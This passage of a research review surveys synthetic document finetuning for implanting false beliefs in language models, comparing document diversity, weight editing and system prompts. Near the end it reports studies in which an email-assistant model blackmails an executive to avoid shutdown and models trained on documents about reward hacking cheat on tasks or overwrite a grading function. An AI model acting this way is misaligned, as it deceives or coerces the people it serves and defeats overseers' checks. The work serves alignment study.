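Slocum and colleagues call these numbers r² in the caption but label them r in the chart. The probability explains about 63% of the variation in answers to open-ended questions if the numbers are r², or about 40% (0.634²) if they are r.

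The result also has two limitations as evidence about fallback. None of the five tests measures indirect use, and the curves predict the trained model's final score rather than how much the training changed it. Even if the training had done nothing, claims that the original model already found likely would still have scored higher, so the probability would still have looked like a good predictor. The five events after the cutoff probably contribute to the fit in this way.

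### Do unlikely claims resist change?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on documents about three false claims: the cake recipe, a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and arithmetic that gives different results in different places. For each claim, the author wrote 20 related statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated controls. One statement related to the planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

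The study uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores a statement between 0 (false) and 1 (true). To build it, the author ran true and false statements about Spanish vocabulary through the model and averaged the activations for each group. If μ_T and μ_F are the two averages and a is the activation for a new statement, then

w = μ_T − μ_F

score = σ(w · a)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is high when the activation points in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on test datasets.

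The table shows the average scores before and after training.

| Claim | Model | Implanted claim | Related statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | Smaller | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake recipe | Larger | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | Smaller | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | Larger | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
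| Variable arithmetic | Smaller | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Variable arithmetic | Larger | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The score for the implanted claim rose in every case. In the smaller model, scores for related statements rose too, but scores for unrelated controls also changed, so the training was less precise. In the larger model, scores for related statements clearly rose only for arithmetic. Its score for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while scores for the statements that follow from that claim hardly changed. We would expect this if a model had learned a claim but still relied on its original knowledge for everything related to it.

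However, the related statements may be too loosely connected to the claim to support that conclusion. A new dwarf planet gives schools only a slight reason to revise their science curricula, so a model that reasoned well might hardly change its score. The author required only that the claim make each statement more likely and did not work out by how much.

Related statements that started with low scores rose the most, and negated statements that started with high scores fell the most. The rank correlation between starting score and change averaged −0.67 for related statements and −0.39 for negated ones. The author concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

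Some of this correlation is expected. A statement that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, and if its first score was high partly by chance, the second will tend to be lower. The control statements showed no systematic trend, which is evidence that chance doesn't explain all of the correlation.

This result is compatible with the finding that plausible claims are easier to implant. In the larger model, the cake claim gained 0.38 and the dwarf planet claim only 0.09, yet the dwarf planet claim ended at 0.94 and the cake claim at 0.47. An unlikely claim can gain more and still end much lower, which leaves more room for the model to fall back on its original knowledge.

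Training on the false claims also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap about the same, but training on math problems reduced it to 0.75, so the falsity of the claims may not be the only cause.

The scores describe internal states, so we can't infer from a score of 0.47 for the cake claim how often the model would write 350 into an oven program. The scores also aren't true probabilities. Before training, the smaller model's scores averaged 0.64 for related statements about arithmetic and 0.59 for the negated ones, but the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1.

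### Changing sides while reasoning

A model could also start from the implanted claim, notice a contradiction and return to its original knowledge. Slocum and colleagues looked for this in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They implanted six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff categories, and asked the model about them directly. They told it to think critically about the reliability of its knowledge and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself.

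The model rarely switched between the implanted claim and the original one, doing so in no more than 10% of cases in either direction. When it did switch, it usually moved to the original claim if the implanted one was egregious, and to the implanted claim if that was more plausible. Longer reasoning barely changed the overall rate of belief.

In one response about cakes, the model mentions the original claim, 350°F, as common advice but still settles on 450°F. For most responses, then, whether the model falls back on its original knowledge seems to depend on which claim it adopts early on.

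The researchers suggest that reasoning models may never have learned to question their firm beliefs, and that future training could change this. The experiment also told the model to examine its knowledge, which a request for a bakery budget would not do. Models might therefore switch between the implanted belief and their original knowledge even less often when nobody asks about the belief, although a long calculation gives them more chances to recall the original number.

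### The same model, two laws of gravity

Whether a model falls back on its original knowledge can depend on the task. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under the implanted inverse cube law it would cut the force to an eighth. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the cubic law used it to solve physics problems but could still recognize it as false. Slocum and colleagues later found the same, with the model recognizing the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

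A search result that contradicts an implanted claim can also make a model fall back on its original knowledge, but here the model received no new evidence. It must have kept enough of that knowledge to recognize the error, and asking it to look for one was enough to make it use what it had kept.

The same request had less effect on more plausible claims. One model had learned the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. The researchers showed it an answer that repeated the claim and told it that the answer came from a different model with some false beliefs. The model made a confused point about a six-week abortion ban, then concluded that the amendment had passed.

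Many other changes to a request don't make models fall back on their original knowledge. The training documents were all in English, but models followed the implanted claims about as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken belief either.

The gravity case suggests that whether a model uses an implanted belief indirectly depends on the kind of task. A model asked to write a program that simulates an orbit would probably use the implanted cubic law, because the task is similar to the physics problems. Correcting homework that uses the cubic law is more like the critique, so the model would probably use the real law there. In most of the published downstream tasks, the model produces something, such as a program, a web page or a plan. Adding proofreading and fact-checking tasks would probably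 reveal more fallback, at least for egregious claims.

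## What in the training makes a belief spread beyond direct questions?

Researchers can't do much about how implausible a claim is, but they control the training documents. Slocum and colleagues varied these documents in several ways, and diversity had the clearest effect on whether models used the belief when not asked about it directly.

### Many documents or many paraphrases

The training set stayed at 40,000 texts while the number of distinct prompts used to write them varied. Each prompt told the writing model what to produce, such as a trade-magazine article about commercial ovens. With many prompts, the texts approached the claim from many angles, while with few, the model wrote thousands of versions of the same few documents. The least diverse set contained only paraphrases of the universe context.

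The number of prompts made little difference on direct questions. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases gave the implanted answer about as often as one trained on the most varied documents. But on tests of how far the claim had spread into the model's wider knowledge, scores rose substantially with the number of prompts.

A model can therefore learn a claim well enough to state it and still fail to use it. All 40,000 texts used to train the paraphrase model restated the claim, so it had plenty of exposure. If the two models had been compared only by asking how hot the oven should be, their training sets would have seemed equally good.

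Slocum and colleagues' explanation is that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim broadly with what it already knows. Paraphrases of a general account of cake baking train the model to predict 450°F only in that setting, while documents as different as an oven repair manual and a pastry school exam train it to predict the same number in settings that have little else in common. A single change to the weights that makes the number available everywhere may be easier to learn than a separate change for each setting, and it would also help in settings the documents never covered, such as code for a smart oven.

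*From Style to Facts* (2025) found that fine-tuned models struggled to recall new knowledge in the middle of reasoning, even when they could state it and had seen examples of its use in multi-step reasoning. The paper suggests a link with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. Similarly, a model trained on one account of cake baking might recall "450°F" when asked about cake, but recall neither the cake nor the temperature when the request starts with oven settings. Training on varied documents gives the model more starting points for recalling the belief.

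Varied documents may also help simply because they cover more of the test's topics. Among thousands of ideas for documents about hot ovens, a few probably deal with kitchen safety. A model trained on them could answer the question about bakery safety rules by recalling one, while a model trained on paraphrases would have nothing similar to recall. Researchers could check this by removing every document about kitchen safety before training and then asking the safety question.

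The least diverse set has another problem as a comparison, because its texts are paraphrases of a summary, while the other sets contain documents such as articles and textbook passages. The first increase in diversity therefore also changes the format, whereas later increases only compare sets of documents.

Paraphrases seem to be a weak way to teach true information as well. *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a paper on teaching a model the contents of a small collection of texts, found that rewording the texts does not add enough diversity. It gives the example of linear algebra, which models learn easily because the web covers it in lecture notes, forum discussions and working code.

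Generating varied documents takes some effort. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer report that the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They then gave the model that wrote the documents a list of names and phrases to avoid, and put randomly generated names in its prompts.

Sutradhar and Roger plan the variety in advance. For each claim, they combine 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, which gives 1,296 possible combinations for about 500 documents. A document can state the claim, elaborate on it, mention it in passing or assume it as background. A model has to assume the claim as background when it writes the oven program, so documents that do the same might be especially good for indirect use. This is a guess, because Sutradhar and Roger did not compare the four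 treatments.

### How much text a claim needs

Slocum and colleagues varied the amount of training text, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, subtle claims and events before the model's knowledge cutoff already scored high on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. With more documents, scores kept rising for egregious claims and on the harder test, in which the model reads descriptions of the real world and the implanted one and picks the likelier.

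In all of these tests, the model is asked about the claim or shown it, so the thresholds apply only to direct answers. Indirect use may need more documents. Most of Slocum and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of training data have the same limitation, which is serious because the diversity experiment found a large difference in indirect use but almost none in answers to direct questions.

The researchers also tried repeating a smaller set of documents. Training always ran for the same number of steps, so a set of 2,000 documents was repeated 20 times. For the more plausible claims, they could use far fewer distinct documents without lowering scores, but scores fell for egregious claims. For example, the score on open-ended questions about the claim that "ignore below" comments make reviewers skip code fell from 80% to 50%.

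Repetition can also make up for a smaller change to the weights. With rank-1 LoRA corrections instead of rank-64 ones, one pass through the 40,000 documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored strong belief.

Despite the diversity result, repeating documents a few times can increase indirect use of a belief. Højmark and Scheurer fixed the training budget at 20.5 million tokens, enough for about 9,600 of their longer documents, and compared one, three, five and seven passes through correspondingly smaller sets. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behavior on downstream tasks, although the model then saw only about 3,200 distinct documents.

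The two results are compatible, since 3,200 documents can still come from many prompts, whereas the 40,000 paraphrases all retell one text. A few thousand varied documents may provide enough variety, and repetition may then help more than adding further variety.

Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of claims and the number of documents per claim. As before, they tested the model on new claims given in its prompt. Training on 40 claims raised the belief rate from 8% to 21% with one document per claim, to 28% with 100, and to 32% with 500. Adding claims had a much larger effect than adding documents per claim. In a separate experiment with 100 documents per claim, the rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

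The model trained on 100 claims did about twice as well as the one trained on 40 claims with 500 documents each, despite having half as many documents in total (10,000 against 20,000). The experiments used different test claims, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the variety of claims mattered more than the number of documents. However, these experiments measured only spread to new claims, using simple questions. Sutradhar and Roger gave the downstream, causal and Fermi tests only to their finished models, so we don't know whether training on more claims also makes the model better at using each one indirectly.

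### Consistency and format

Slocum and colleagues started with a set of poor documents and had Claude revise them, improving one feature at a time, to see which improvements mattered. Some of the original documents contradicted the universe context, some supported it only vaguely and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with the universe context, or having them support it more directly, raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

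Consistency matters because a document that gives 350°F by mistake reinforces the original claim. It is less clear that direct support helps a model use the belief indirectly, and Slocum and colleagues do not discuss indirect use separately here. Documents that state the temperature outright should teach a model to state it, but a report on kitchen safety that takes 450°F for granted might better prepare it to write oven code.

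Slocum and colleagues also compared documents with plain expository text, which explains the claim without posing as an article or a textbook. The documents worked better, even with the same total number of tokens. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model was trained to predict both sides. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's replies produced weaker belief. For these comparisons, too, they describe the effect on belief but don't report indirect use separately.

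Two studies from 2026 examine both training format and behavior beyond direct questions, and they seem to disagree. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on political conversations affected a separate gender-bias task. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' sentiment on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), of Compassion in Machine Learning, found that documents worked better. Their document-trained model scored 77% on a benchmark of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on comparable instructions and answers, and it also showed more concern for humans.

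The political conversations expressed opinions, while the documents about factory farming presented information, so they differed in more than format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared formats more directly, but their benchmark covers the same subject as the training. Neither study implanted a specific fact that a later task could use correctly or incorrectly.

*From Style to Facts* concludes that unstructured documents are poor material for teaching a model new knowledge by fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with SDF's high scores, unless using tens of thousands of documents per claim compensates for the format. The paper also found numbers much harder to teach than categories or emotional facts. If this holds for SDF, the claim that cakes bake at 450°F may spread less easily than an equally implausible claim without a number. The four plausibility categories don't separate claims with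 numbers from those without.

One format change, leaving the tag unmasked, did lower the causal implications score, which measures indirect use. This effect is surprising because the tag is a tiny part of a 500-token document and should be easy to learn. Without an explanation or a replication, the result is weak evidence about what makes beliefs spread.

### Whether the sources look credible

Slocum and colleagues found that their documents worked equally well whether they attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones or to nobody in particular. They had Claude rewrite the finished documents in these three ways because earlier research suggested that models might learn more from sources that look reliable.

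Replacing technical language with everyday language in the training documents reduced belief on some tests, most of all when the model compared descriptions of the two worlds. Those descriptions are highly technical, so the model may have had less practice with their vocabulary. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is hard to identify.

Explicitly warning that the training documents were false reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly affected belief in more plausible ones. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. The models could tell from the notice that the documents were false when asked to judge them, but this did not stop the training from working.

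An instruction to pretend did stop it. The training texts in this experiment were conversations in which the system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to act as if they were true. After the researchers removed that prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but didn't prevent it in every category.

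These experiments are about belief in general, so credibility could still matter for indirect use. A model might repeat a claim labeled false in training when asked about it, but be less likely to use that claim when writing a budget or a program.

### Training for a known task

Researchers who need a model to use a claim in one particular test can tailor the training to that test. Højmark and Scheurer got their best improvement in recall by putting the prompts from their evaluation at the start of the training documents. The model then learns to associate the claim with those prompts. This worked well with some models, but others began to write like web pages and became much worse as chat assistants, so Højmark and Scheurer largely abandoned the method.

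This is useful for a honeypot, where the researcher knows the requests in advance. But it makes the model's use of the belief less indirect, as do documents written to be closer to the test. Diverse documents are more promising for tasks nobody planned for.

Diverse training data has to include situations where the implanted material is irrelevant. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example conversation was reasonable, but nearly all of them called for a clarifying question, and the model started asking for clarification even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. The researchers' explanation is that if the data always show a situation together with the desired response, a model can do well in training by learning to give that response everywhere. A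 set of cake documents could cover hundreds of settings and still have this flaw if the oven temperature is relevant in all of them.

In the same project, training on documents made the model better at naming the intended traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. Planning and rewriting the documents more carefully seemed to help, but Google DeepMind changed several things at once and did not test each separately.

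A much larger set of documents does not guarantee wider effects either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. They contained about 340 million tokens, 17 times as many as Slocum and colleagues use for one claim. The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the training scenarios, but made no significant difference on average when the model worked as an agent. This result may not apply to implanted factual beliefs, because the documents concerned conduct and the model went through extensive reasoning training before the tests. The documents were also all about AIs facing similar choices, which leaves open whether a smaller, more varied set would have had wider effects.

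## Can a prompt or a direct edit of the weights do the same?

SDF needs thousands of documents and usually a new training run for each claim. It takes less work to state the claim in the system prompt, or to find the weights that seem to store the original claim and overwrite them. Slocum and colleagues tried both methods on their 24 claims. The weight-edited models mostly failed to use the claims indirectly, but the prompted models used them about as readily as the SDF models did. Prompting's success is a problem for the tests, because there are good reasons to doubt that a prompted model believes what it reads.

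### Overwriting a single fact

The editing method was AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024). It builds on evidence that language models recall facts largely in a few middle layers. Part of each layer acts like a lookup table. It represents the subject of a sentence, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, as a list of numbers k, called the key. It then multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get the value, Wk, which carries the information that the model then states (here, 350°F).

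To change the answer, an editor works out which value v would make the model state 450°F, then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the cake key now retrieves 450°F. For any other key k₀, the result is

W′k₀ = Wk₀ + (v − Wk)(kᵀk₀) / (kᵀk)

The second term is the side effect of the edit, and it grows with the overlap between k₀ and k. AlphaEdit limits this by allowing only changes that preserve the values for a large sample of other keys. Slocum and colleagues took this sample from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia.

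AlphaEdit does well on the tests its developers designed it for. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The edited model preferred the new answer for 99% of the edited prompts and 93% of reworded ones, but its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 69%. In longer runs, performance held steady through 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000.

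A reworded prompt is still a direct question, though, and an edit may not influence answers to less direct requests. According to the second formula, the edit mainly affects keys that overlap with k, and a request for a bakery's maintenance budget might never produce one. The edit could still take effect if the model happened to write about cake temperatures partway through its answer, but nothing in the edit makes that more likely. AlphaEdit's protection may even hinder indirect use, because it is meant to leave the processing of ordinary text unchanged.

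Before anyone compared editing with SDF, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, their paper, found that the leading methods often failed to do this. Its questions went no more than two steps beyond the edited fact, so the bakery budget is probably a harder test.

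### Splitting a story into edits

AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new object. "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F" fits this format easily, with 450°F as the new object. A universe context is several paragraphs long, so Slocum and colleagues turned each clause into a one-sentence claim and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the claim in this format.

They struggled to give each edit enough context without making it too long. For the false claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. Adding the year, the state and the topic solves this but makes the key less precise. AlphaEdit takes the key from the activations at the last token of the subject, which also reflect everything earlier in the sentence, so the edit may attach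 the new value to the whole wordy phrase instead of the amendment. The best results came from short subjects and objects placed close together, with just enough context for each sentence to make sense on its own.

The format also works better for changing an existing fact than for adding an invented one. Dr. Marconi, the discoverer in the Fibonacci claim, is imaginary, so there is no stored fact about him for an edit to overwrite.

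Editing in many wordings of each claim did not consistently help. The edited models often picked up one detail or consequence of the story without forming a coherent belief. The number of edits is unlikely to be the reason, since a universe context has perhaps a few dozen clauses, far fewer than the 5,000 edits at which Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit deteriorate. Part of the reason might be that AlphaEdit did not suit the model. In the reproduction study, its advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models, and Slocum and colleagues edited a model with 70 billion parameters, much larger than the ones in that study. Their result is therefore good evidence against splitting a story into AlphaEdit edits, but weaker evidence against weight editing in general.

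### A persuasive system prompt

To test prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best when the model had to compare descriptions of the two worlds. This prompt did better than pasting in the universe context, with or without 20 sample exchanges. Eight of those exchanges followed the false claim, and the other 12 gave true answers about unrelated subjects.

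With the best prompt, the model used the implanted claim indirectly about as readily as the SDF model did. In the published answers about Fibonacci trading, it also cited the invented research just as confidently.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models' scores fell only slightly, while the prompted models' scores fell substantially. In the Kansas example, the prompt had left the model's original knowledge intact. The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, and it used the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the invented "Value the Unborn". In a separate test, which asked it to find the error in an answer that repeated the false claim, it added that 59% had voted against.

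Combining the methods did not reliably strengthen belief. Adding the system prompt to an SDF model slightly raised belief in subtle claims and events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered belief in egregious claims. Perhaps stating such a claim outright prompts the model to check it.

### Why indirect use is not enough to show belief

Lucassen argues that putting a false claim in the system prompt does not produce the kind of belief that researchers want, so he counts it as a false positive when a prompted model does well on a test of belief. Tests based on downstream tasks, causal implications and Fermi estimates all give false positives by this standard.

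A prompted model might write 450°F into the smart-oven program because it believes the claim in its prompt. Or it might use the claim only because it's there, as an accountant might use a client's sales forecast without believing it. The code would be the same either way, so we can't tell from the code which explanation is right.

One reply is that the prompted model did believe the claim until the warning about false training gave it a good reason to stop. This is partly right, because a prompted model can see the passage the claim came from and so can identify which claim to doubt. An SDF model would have to work out which of its many beliefs is false without such a passage. Part of the difference under scrutiny may come from how easily each model can find the suspect claim.

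But prompted models also often backed down in debates, where the opponent only argued against the claim. The arguments in the published Kansas debates are poor. The prompted model's opponent mostly argues that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would not have led straight to a six-week abortion ban. The model eventually concedes that its account is "problematic", although it never gives the true result. The SDF model's opponent mostly argues that a margin of four percentage points is too narrow for such an immediate legal change, and the SDF model keeps defending the false result.

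Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It mostly classified implanted claims as true whether they came from SDF or a prompt, so this test does not settle the question either. Here too, telling the models to scrutinize their beliefs made the difference clearer, because it lowered the probe's result more for the prompted models.

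The same indirect use is better evidence of belief when it comes from an SDF model, because the model's context contains no statement of the claim to comply with. The model might still be playing a role it learned in training, so researchers also need to test it with scrutiny, debate and situations where a false answer would do harm. For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the model believes the claim or is only complying or playing a role. For example, a researcher who controls the whole conversation and only needs the model to assume 450°F while it writes some code could skip SDF and use a prompt.

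### One model for any claim

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the effects of SDF. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model to treat the contents of a special tag in its prompt as prior knowledge. Each training example begins with a claim in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the claim is true. The model receives the tag as input but is trained to predict only the document. The researchers then put a claim that was not in the training data into the tag and use the model as an ordinary chat model.

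Their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, learned from almost 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. Implanting 50 claims separately, at 10,000 documents each, would take about the same number of documents, so the method saves documents only when researchers want to test more than about 50 claims.

The training does not specify how the model should use the tag. The model could learn to treat the contents as knowledge or to write whatever agrees with them, since either would help it predict the documents.

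Under the strict score, a response fails if it gives the prompt as its source, even if only in the model's reasoning with a phrase like "the provided facts state". The original Qwen3-8B scores close to zero on the three indirect tests because, when it goes along with a claim in the tag, it almost always mentions where the claim came from.

The rule makes sense if the goal is for the model to treat the claim like something it learned in its original training. But people often believe what they read in an encyclopedia and still say where they read it, so citing a source doesn't show disbelief. Leaving out the source doesn't show belief either. The published Fibonacci answers from Slocum and colleagues' prompted model never mention the system prompt, so they would apparently satisfy the rule, yet prompted models often drop a claim under scrutiny.

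On simple questions about unseen claims, the original model scored 9%, while models trained on 100 and 10,000 claims scored 65% and 86%. So beyond the first hundred claims, each tenfold increase added roughly 10 percentage points. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the test easier. Scores were lower on claims from two public datasets, rising from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000. In the same comparison, scores on the researchers' own claims rose from about 54% to 76%.

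On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the main model used unseen claims nearly as often as models trained with SDF on each claim separately. The exception was events after the cutoff, which are usually the easiest claims to implant with SDF. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events and tended to attribute them to the prompt. It also cited the prompt far more often in downstream tasks, perhaps because a practical task makes the model check its instructions, which include the claim, more closely.

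One clear advantage of the method over implanting claims separately is that it does less damage to a model's ability to recognize invented things. Sutradhar and Roger compared the probability a model gives that real entities are real with the probability it gives that made-up ones are. The gap was 0.94 for the original model, 0.84 for the prompt-conditioned model and 0.62 for the separate SDF models.

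It is less clear whether the method will work on stronger models. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, the larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the claim in the tag about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Ordinary SDF has not shown this problem so far. Slocum and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that it worked equally well or better on the larger ones.

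### Rewarding the model for not citing its source

To reduce citations, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A judge gave a reward of 1 if the response treated the claim as true and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The training also included ordinary requests, for which the model earned rewards by answering as the original model had.

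The model then cited the prompt less on the indirect tests, but it still trailed separate SDF on downstream tasks. It kept to the claim in 55% of conversations where a user rejected the claim twice, up from 47%, but did slightly worse than before on questions that took the original claim for granted.

The reward is almost the same as the score. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before, which makes the improved scores harder to trust. They tested the model on kinds of questions not used in training, but this only shows that what it learned carries over to new questions, not whether it believes the claims more.

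The researchers' failed attempts show how easily this training can go wrong. An early reward gave some credit to responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model followed the claim 95% of the time, but 78% to 93% of those responses to direct questions cited the prompt. Another attempt required at least 200 characters of reasoning, and the model learned to meet the minimum with little actual reasoning. With a higher learning rate, its reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 100%.

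As a separate check, they used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from a model's intermediate layers into a ranked list of words. They applied it just after the model had read the tag and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong".

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
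| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| Separate SDF model | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Separate SDF model | A false claim from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | True | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model shows almost no sign of rejecting the false claims. This is better evidence than the belief rate because the reward never involved the lens, but the model may have learned not to check what is in the tag. When the researchers put a different set of false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models still registered them as false to some extent, averaging 0.31 to 0.34. When the same statements were inside the tag, the averages were 0.01 or less. A model that had stopped checking the tag's contents would produce this pattern whether or not it believed them.

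The lens also predicted poorly which claims the model would defend. Before reinforcement learning, the number of falsity words a claim produced had essentially no relation to whether the model kept to that claim after two challenges. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep to claims that produced more falsity words, though the relation was only moderate.

### A first audit

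Sutradhar and Roger hoped that auditors could use the tag to change what a model believes about its situation and see whether it then behaves differently. They tried this in a known test scenario, where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at 5 p.m. They counted how often the model used the affair to put pressure on the executive.

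The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B after both stages of training because the 8-billion-parameter model almost never blackmailed anyone. They placed the same information in different parts of the prompt. In one version, they stated that the scenario was a real deployment. In another, they gave the assistant the goal of achieving business results without worrying much about ethics.

| Added information | Blackmail with no addition | With the addition in the tag | With the addition in the system prompt |
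|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 13 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Results matter more than ethics | 11 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The claim that the scenario was real made no clear difference. It had little chance to help, because even without it the model said it might be in a test in only 5 of 120 runs.

The goal increased blackmail only when it was in the ordinary system prompt, possibly because of the wording. The system prompt gave the goal as an instruction to the model ("Your primary goal is to..."), while the tag gave it as a statement about Alex, the assistant the model plays. A model could accept the statement as true without treating it as an instruction.

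The training had also changed the model's behavior before the researchers added anything. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model in 33 of 240. An auditor who used the trained model to learn about the original would have seriously underestimated how often the original blackmails.

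## Do implanted claims change what a model chooses to do?

A model uses the claims about baking and Fibonacci ratios as information for a task that someone else has chosen. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F writes a different number into the oven program, but it is still trying to write a good program. Other claims could affect whether a model does its job honestly, trusts the people it deals with or follows a rule. For example, Wang and colleagues found that an implanted belief could lead a misaligned model to act in a way that revealed its misalignment.

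Such claims are harder to test because a fact alone doesn't determine how to act. A model that comes to believe most people are selfish might guard against them, try to reform them or become selfish itself. So even if its behavior changes after training, the change may not follow from the claim.

### Documents about a model that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model that only reads about reward hacking will start to do it. They generated two sets of documents about Claude. In one, Claude tries to maximize its reward and often exploits flaws in the scoring. In the other, it does what users intend and never exploits such flaws. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it and use the related vocabulary about equally often, so a difference between models trained on the two sets should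 come from what the documents claim.

The researchers took pretrained models that had not yet learned to act as assistants, trained them further, and then gave them tasks that invite cheating. In one task, the model was asked to list possible donors to a political campaign and told that only the number of people and their wealth would count. A model cheated if it padded the list with rich people who had no apparent interest in donating. The prompt also included a few sample answers that did not involve cheating.

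| | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the task, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacked the task, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoned about maximizing reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoned about maximizing reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

These were the most capable models in the study. Of the other models, one did not hack more after the first set of documents, and another did not hack less after the second. The second set slightly increased reasoning about reward, probably because some of its documents present doing what users want as the best way to earn reward.

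A pretrained model predicts text, so if it has learned that Claude cheats and treats the answer as Claude's, it will tend to write an answer that cheats. It need not have decided to cheat because of something it learned about the world. A claim about the model itself is probably easier to turn into behavior than one about ovens, because believing it is almost the same as acting on it.

Realistic training as an assistant removed most of the worst effects. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only answer format, the Haiku model trained on documents in which Claude hacks tried to overwrite the function that grades its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. Fuller assistant training reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero. Milder effects, such as giving users the political answers they would like, sometimes remained but were much weaker.

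However, the documents may still have influenced the models in ways the tests no longer detected. Hu and colleagues took models that reasoned very little about reward after assistant training and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them hacked more, but the ones previously trained on documents that described Claude reward hacking reasoned about reward substantially more often.

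### Beliefs about graders

A claim about someone else can change a model's behavior only if the model's choices depend on what that person or system does. Højmark and colleagues, who implanted opposite claims about which coding style graders prefer, also used their method to study honesty in two checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. In the test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

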